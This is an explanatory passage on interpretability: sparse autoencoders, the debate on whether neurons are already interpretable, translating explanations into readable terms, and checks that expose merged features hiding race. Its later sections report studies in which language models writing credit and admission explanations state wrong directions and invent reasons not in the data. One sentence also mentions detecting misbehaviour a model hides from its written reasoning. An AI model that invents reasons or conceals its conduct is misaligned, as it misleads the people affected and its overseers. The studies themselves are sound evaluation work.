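$$z = \max(0,\, W_1 a + b), \qquad \hat{a} = W_2 z, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active entries, so nearly all of *z* is zero for each input. Each entry of *z* is a new feature. Ideally, "cat face" and "car front" will get one entry each.

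The features still have no names. To label one, a researcher collects the texts or pictures that activate it most strongly and writes a description of what they share, or has a language model write it. Researchers usually check the description by testing whether someone who has only that description can predict when the feature will be active.

A convincing label doesn't prove that the network uses the feature. Madsen and colleagues note that a sparse feature can help to rebuild an activation without being part of the network's computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Sparse autoencoders, and classifiers trained on activations, can produce plausible explanations even for an untrained network with random weights.

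### The return to single neurons

In 2026 several groups questioned whether the second network, the sparse autoencoder, was necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's own neurons were as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's, and used those neurons to trace how the model reached its outputs.

The broadest claim came in October from Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to establish the earlier view. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the classic examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design and found 99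 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

For language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each set a *pole*. Preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Many poles that appear to mix several concepts turn out to represent one concept that has broadened. One neuron began by detecting "iy", went on to "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many of the weaker activations a researcher examines.

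Two studies in November supplied more systematic evidence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a language model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron responded to prompts on two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a Gospel's author, but it added the name "John" in both cases. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, though those neurons generally represented related concepts.

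In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model, given only a description, judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage of text and was right 95 per cent of the time. The comparison passages were random, so a description of only the general topic would often have been enough. In a harder test, predicted activations repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage caused by switching a neuron off.

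Tigges and colleagues also silenced the weakest 92 per cent or so of neuron activations on each pass, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, applied the same error tolerance to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Even if individual neurons are readable in a large model, many more of them may be involved in each token.

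Other researchers doubt that the new picture changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them combine.

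The evidence now favours the view that most neurons in the language models examined have a describable role, but it doesn't show that anyone can interpret a whole model. In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to decompose models completely. The team now prioritises work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning.

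### Labels for researchers and terms for users

A feature that a researcher can label may still not be in an end user's terms. Suppose a bank's language model marks a complaint letter as low priority, and a researcher finds that the most influential features are "polite closing phrase", "second item in a list" and "number after a currency sign". Even if all three labels are accurate, the complaints officer can't tell from them whether the model took account of the customer's claim that the bank had charged them twice.

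The labels describe whatever units the network uses, at whatever level of detail it uses them. Tests of these labels measure whether a description predicts activations, often with another model as the judge, so a description could get a perfect score and still be as useless to the officer as a standardised income.

There are also too many features. In the model Tigges and colleagues studied, the reduced set still had 320 active neurons per token among a layer's selected units. Someone would have to group them under headings the officer recognises, such as "evidence of a bank error". If the developer adds up the contributions within each group, interactions can distort the totals, as they do for one-hot columns. Using TCAV to search for the officer's own concepts avoids the grouping but finds only what the officer thought to ask about.

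So the labels are closer to a codebook for the model-ready space than to an interpretable feature space. That may be what a developer looking for a fault needs, but other readers also need the labels translated into familiar terms.

### New words or familiar ones

All of this assumes that a familiar term exists. Where it doesn't, Hewitt and colleagues want people to coin new words. They say a useful new word is general enough to reuse in many situations and specific enough to convey something precise. They trained new words into a language model's vocabulary while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One word controlled the length of answers and another made them more varied. The demonstration shows that a new word can help control a model, but it doesn't establish that existing words were inadequate, because both properties already have ordinary names.

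The AlphaZero experiment, which Lisa Schut and colleagues published in 2025, is a better test. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, so there was little reason to expect it to end up with human ideas. The researchers looked for directions in its activations that distinguished the lines of play it chose from inferior ones. They kept as concepts only the directions that another network could learn from examples and that did not simply reproduce patterns in human games. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions illustrating the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and attempted new positions based on the same concepts.

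All four did better at the end than at the start, but the result is only suggestive. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. Some of the gain could have come from practice, since no separate group trained without AlphaZero's moves. The result also shows people learning from examples, without a new word for what they learned.

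One argument for familiar terms is that invented concepts slowed readers down in Lage and colleagues' experiments. A grandmaster may spend hours learning an idea that wins games, but a child welfare screener or a rejected borrower has little reason to spend that long on an explanation.

Existing language may also be able to describe features that no single word names. For example, "the V shape shared by a cat's face and the front of a car" describes an unnamed feature in familiar words. Tigges and colleagues' agents also wrote their descriptions in ordinary language. But language models learn from human writing, so their features are probably easier to put into words than those of AlphaZero or a model trained on protein data.

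A developer can estimate whether familiar terms leave something out. Yeh and colleagues describe a *completeness score*, which compares the network's accuracy with the best accuracy achievable from its concept scores alone:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{accuracy from concepts} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the network} - \text{chance}}$$

If a network is 90 per cent accurate on ten equally common classes, where chance accuracy is 10 per cent, and the concepts alone allow 74 per cent, their completeness is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.8. Omitting a single concept can lower completeness from 1 to 0. Yeh and colleagues show this with a model whose answer depends on whether an odd number of its yes-or-no inputs are "yes", where each input is a concept. The score can also be too high because of leakage, in which a flexible classifier extracts information from the concept scores that the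 concepts' names don't convey.

When completeness is low, the developer should look at the cases where predictions from the named concepts are wrong and try to describe what those cases have in common. A short phrase is often enough. If no short phrase works, a new word is worth teaching to readers who will meet the concept often enough to justify learning it. Chess professionals and radiologists are much more likely to do so than borrowers.

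## Checking that a readable explanation still describes the model

Translating an explanation into familiar terms can introduce mistakes that seldom show in the finished chart. Zytek and colleagues, who named the interpretable feature space, acknowledge that any format other than the model-ready one risks lowering an explanation's fidelity. A developer can also deliberately bias an explanation by how they choose the bins or the formula behind a broad concept.

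Shortening an explanation also loses information about the model. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) describes a trade-off in which simpler explanations represent a complex model less faithfully. The child welfare tool's default list of ten features, for example, left out every smaller contribution.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how correctly an explanation describes what the model does. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec (2018) distinguish it from *accuracy*, which is how well an explanation predicts what happens in new cases. The pneumonia model shows how the two can differ. "Asthma lowered the predicted risk of death" described that model faithfully but was dangerous as a guide to treating patients. If a developer had changed the chart to show asthma raising the risk, it would have been a better guide to treatment, but it would have misdescribed the model and hidden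 the fault from the doctors.

Readers often want an explanation to be accurate about the world, and they mistake its fidelity to the model for that accuracy. An estate agent wants to know whether being near the bay makes houses more expensive, but a chart of feature contributions shows only that it raised one model's prediction. Readable terms probably make this mistake more likely, because "Ocean proximity: near bay, +$8,000" looks like a fact about houses, while `ocean_prox_nearbay` 1.00 obviously comes from software.

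Karimi (2026), in *Position*, sorts questions by what they are about. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world, and answering it takes a causal model of the world. Answering a question about how a program weighs its inputs takes only a causal model of the program. A contribution chart can help with the second kind of question but not the first. Developers can reduce confusion between the two by writing "raised the predicted price" instead of "raised the price".

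### How merging can hide a feature

The dishonest developer who folds race into "socioeconomic factors" doesn't have to falsify any number. Suppose a model scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and three features make these contributions to one defendant's score:

| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Race | +0.9 |
| Income | −0.5 |
| Housing | −0.3 |
| "Socioeconomic factors" (all three) | +0.1 |

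A chart with only the last row makes the defendant's background look almost irrelevant, although race raised the score by 0.9. The bars still add up to the right total. To expose the problem, an auditor can compare the net contribution with the gross one, which ignores the signs:

$$\frac{\left|\sum_i \phi_i\right|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|} = \frac{|0.9 - 0.5 - 0.3|}{0.9 + 0.5 + 0.3} = \frac{0.1}{1.7} \approx 0.06$$

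A ratio near 1 means the merged features mostly pushed in the same direction, and a ratio near 0 means they cancelled out. Here the chart does not show 94 per cent of the movement inside the group.

The ratio detects only cancellation. If income and housing had instead contributed +0.3 and +0.2, the net and gross figures would both be 1.4 and the ratio would be 1, but the chart would still not show that race accounted for nearly two thirds of the total. So an auditor should also check the largest contribution within each group, and a developer should never merge a feature that the law treats separately. Comparing the net and gross figures requires a contribution for each feature, so if the developer calculated only one Shapley value for the whole group, someone has to run the algorithm again with the features separated.

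Bins can hide a pattern in the same way. Suppose the model adds 0.6 to the score of defendants aged 18 to 20 and subtracts 0.2 from the score of those aged 21 to 29. If a dataset has equal numbers of people at each age, the average for "aged 18 to 29" is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.6 - 9 \times 0.2}{12} = 0$$

A global chart with that band would suggest that being a young adult makes no difference, even though the average size of the contributions, ignoring signs, is 0.3.

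### Six checks

A developer can test a translated explanation in this order:

1. Add up the bars. They should sum to the prediction minus the baseline, a property that Sarpong and Commey call completeness. If a chart for the earlier price example showed location's 55 but not income's −15, the code would have lost a feature. A shortened chart needs a bar for "all other features" to pass. With LIME, the developer should compare the surrogate's estimate with the model's output instead.
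2. Compare net with gross in every merged feature. A small net figure from a large gross one, such as 0.1 from 1.7, means that the label hides opposing effects.
3. Change a readable feature, run the model again and compare. Suppose the chart says that being near the bay added $8,000. The developer changes the block to "near ocean" and reruns every preparation step. If the prediction stays the same, the model may be treating both as "coastal", and the label needs to say so. The change needn't equal the bar, because a Shapley value is an average over many orders. But if the price moves in the opposite direction from the one the chart suggests, the developer should find out why.
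4. Repeat the calculation with other random samples and slightly different bin edges. The explanation fails if the main reasons change places or a large bar changes sign.
5. Mark filled-in values. The failure here is a guess that looks like a measurement. Zytek and colleagues' version of the forest data has an extra column that records whether each elevation is a filled-in value. An unmarked guess doesn't reduce fidelity, since the model really did receive that number, but it misinforms the reader about the world.
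6. Ask readers to predict the model's output for new cases. If people who have seen the explanation do no better than people who haven't, it has not helped them understand the model. The cases should include some that a likely misreading would get wrong, such as two similar blocks, one near the bay and one near the ocean.

A chart can pass the first five checks and still mislead readers, because only the last check involves them. That check is also the most expensive, so it makes sense to fix any arithmetic errors before running it.

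These checks can find errors but can't prove there are none. In the *Pyreal* paper, Zytek and colleagues left formal verification of translated explanations to future work. The theorems described earlier cover individual steps such as rescaling and one-hot encoding. Verifying a whole translation would require a similar proof for every step, including lookups such as mapping coordinates to neighbourhoods.

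Proving that a translation is correct would first require defining "correct". The definition could be that each readable feature gets the contribution the algorithm would have given it as a direct input. This works for "near bay", which corresponds to one setting of the encoded columns, but not, as it stands, for "San Bruno", because that name covers many pairs of coordinates and the model may predict a different price for each. Even a complete proof wouldn't show whether the agent understands the label as the developer meant it.

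### Explanations written by language models

Developers increasingly use a language model to turn feature contributions into sentences. This extra step can introduce errors. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two parts, both built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One part, the Narrator, receives a list of features with their values and SHAP contributions, a note on what the model predicts, and a few sample explanations in the style the user wants. It might turn "living area, 2,090 square feet, 16,382.07" into a sentence saying that the living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400.

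The Grader then scores the text:

| Grade | Scale | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 or 1 | 4 | Whether the values and directions in the text are correct |
| Completeness | 0 to 2 | 2 | Whether the text gives every feature, value and direction |
| Fluency | 0 to 4 | 1 | How closely the style matches the user's samples |
| Conciseness | 0 to 4 | 1 | Whether the text stays within a set number of words per feature |

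A simple formula scores conciseness, and GPT-4o assigns the other three grades. Each grade is worth up to 4 points with these weights, so the maximum total is 16. Software can hide any text that scores too low and show the ordinary chart instead.

A developer should require a pass on accuracy whatever the total score, because a threshold on the total could admit a false explanation and reject accurate ones. A false explanation that is otherwise perfect gets 12 points. Without any samples to imitate, the Narrator wrote texts that had perfect accuracy grades but averaged only 11.3 because they were wordy and in the wrong style.

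The Grader's accuracy ratings matched human labels on 48 of 50 test explanations. Sixteen of the 50 contained deliberate errors, and the Grader rated one of those as accurate. Zytek and colleagues had adjusted its instructions until it did well on these same 50, so it may do worse on new explanations.

Giving the Narrator samples improved its style but lowered its accuracy grades. With five hand-written samples, average accuracy fell from 4.0 to 3.1 out of 4, while conciseness rose from 0.9 to 3.7. Grading errors caused part of the drop in accuracy. The Grader marked down phrases such as "the larger file size", possibly because it had no information about typical sizes, and it rejected a correct explanation about a poisonous mushroom.

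Some samples also didn't clearly separate fidelity from accuracy. One read, "This house is cheaper because it has less above ground living space". The SHAP values supported a statement about the model's prediction, but the sample was about the house's actual price. A Grader that checks only values and directions would probably accept it.

### Errors, omissions and invented reasons

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. For each decision, the models received the person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP values. Another language model extracted the claims from each explanation so that the researchers could compare them with the SHAP output. In a manual check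 of 100 explanations, the extraction was entirely correct for 94.

| Language model | Values correct (%) | Directions correct (%) | Ranks correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

These error rates are per feature. With three features per text, Claude's 1.4 per cent error rate for directions means up to about 4 per cent of its texts had at least one direction wrong. The more expensive models did much better than the small ones, and models released since may do even better. But a lender that explains thousands of refusals a day has a reason to choose a cheaper one.

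In 86 per cent of the cases where the text got the direction of a feature's effect wrong, it presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors "plausible falsehoods". In the German credit data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, which sounds wrong, and GPT-4o mini never described this effect correctly. An applicant who believed the explanation might open an account and weaken their next application.

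GPT-4o mini made a similar mistake with employees who had one to five years' experience. That experience always counted in their favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men were in that group, so it described the most important feature's direction correctly for only 37 per cent of women, compared with 70 per cent of men. This gap can arise even if the language model doesn't respond to sex, because a mistake about one common value affects the people who have that value.

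Sometimes none of the three features supported the decision, and two of the language models made up a reason. They told students who had never failed a class that their record showed past difficulties. GPT-4o mini told employees who had received outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers". It also blamed some students' poor health, although its instructions said the predictive model had not used health.

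Omissions were less common. All five language models mentioned at least 94 per cent of the features they had to explain. But this count treats every feature alike, and leaving out the main reason is worse than leaving out a minor one. *NEURON* (2026), which presents a system for explaining clinical predictions, instead weights features by their contributions and reports that the system's texts covered 94 per cent of the total SHAP weight.

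Irrelevant material can also crowd out relevant material when there is a word limit. Claude told 38 per cent of non-white law school applicants, but 12 per cent of white ones, that race and gender had played no part in the decision. Texts with this disclaimer mentioned 11 per cent of the less important features, compared with 24 per cent for texts without it.

Automatic checking can remove many of the factual errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) had a language model list the rank, direction and value that a text gave for each feature. Ordinary code compared the list with the SHAP output, and a language model rewrote the text to fix any mismatch. Of the 100 texts from the worst of four runs, 31 had errors at first. Three still had errors after Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both the listing and the rewriting. When the system also gave step-by-step instructions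 for each correction, nine texts still had errors.

This check catches a wrong number but not an invented reason. If a text correctly says that long experience lowered a score, then adds that experienced staff become complacent, the SHAP output contains nothing to check the added claim against. He and Martens report that earlier researchers tried to measure how plausible such additions were by how predictable the wording was to a language model, with little success. For a refusal letter, a fixed sentence that software fills in with the feature, value and direction is safer because it leaves no room for an invented reason, though it is duller to read.

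### Whether the prose informs or persuades

Readers tend to prefer these texts to charts, according to research cited by Van den Bulck and colleagues, but it is less clear whether readers learn more from the texts. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this with a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations and also took the place of human readers, making 2,730 judgements in five experiments.

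In one experiment, the two judges estimated how large the error in each forecast was. All of them saw the data and the SHAP values, and some also saw an explanation in prose, which either described that week or came from a different week:

| Prose shown | Correct (%) | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 3.81 |
| About the right week | 47.9 | 3.95 |
| About a different week | 45.8 | 3.90 |

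Neither the correct text nor the irrelevant text significantly changed accuracy. The correct text raised confidence significantly, and the irrelevant text raised it by nearly as much, though that increase just missed significance. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text mattered more than its content. Both increases were small, about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

Another experiment produced a larger effect. The researchers corrupted some of the inputs, making earlier winter weeks look unusually low and summer weeks unusually high, and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable.

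| Inputs | Correct without prose (%) | Correct with prose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| Corrupted | 30.0 | 15.0 |

When given prose, the judges were more willing to call any forecast reliable. Their success rate rose slightly on normal weeks but halved on corrupted ones. The texts described the SHAP values for the corrupted inputs as if nothing were wrong. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the model and still lead readers to trust a forecast they should doubt. Lukassen and colleagues suggest putting a separate warning about unusual inputs before the text, so that fluent writing doesn't obscure it.

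The judges were language models, so these results are only indirect evidence about people. The researchers think fluent writing may sway people even more easily, but they did not test this. The sixth check would test it if a developer gave some readers the chart alone and others the chart with prose, and recorded their predictions and confidence.

### Performance and privacy

Developers can avoid translation errors by building the model on readable features, but the model may then predict less well. Zytek and colleagues list this as a risk but don't measure it. In Rossberg and colleagues' smoking data, predictions got worse almost entirely because the model used only five features, whether or not those features were clear. Among 1,000 people, half of them smokers, the model would make about 80 more mistakes.

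The other risk of such a model is that it misses unexpected patterns. If doctors had removed asthma from the pneumonia data because its apparent protective effect made no sense, they would have lost a clue that aggressive treatment was working. Zytek and colleagues don't estimate how often such models miss patterns. To look for them, a developer can train a second model on all the features, without using it to make decisions, and examine the cases that only this model gets right.

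Readability can also reduce privacy. A passer-by who sees "HIV: positive" on a screen learns a diagnosis, which a column called `dx17` would have hidden. Zytek and colleagues accept that developers may sometimes have to give up readable labels for this reason. But a code protects a patient only from people who can't look it up, so restricting who can open the explanation is a better safeguard. A broader label such as "long-term illness" discloses less, but it has the same concealment problems as any merged feature. Sometimes the readable form is more private, since a neighbourhood's name reveals less than the coordinates of someone's home.

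Some explanations expose more data than a chart does. An explanation that includes similar past cases may show the reader another person's record. A link from an average pulse to the full recording gives a surgeon useful detail, but other staff may have no reason to see the recording.

Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that a language model needs the person's actual details, as well as the SHAP values, to write a coherent explanation. If another company runs the language model, those details leave the institution. A lender can avoid this by running an open model on its own computers, or limit it by sending only the features the explanation has to mention. In Van den Bulck and colleagues' tests, leaving out race, sex, age and health also stopped the language models almost entirely from blaming students' health or adding disclaimers about race, but the models still got other features wrong.
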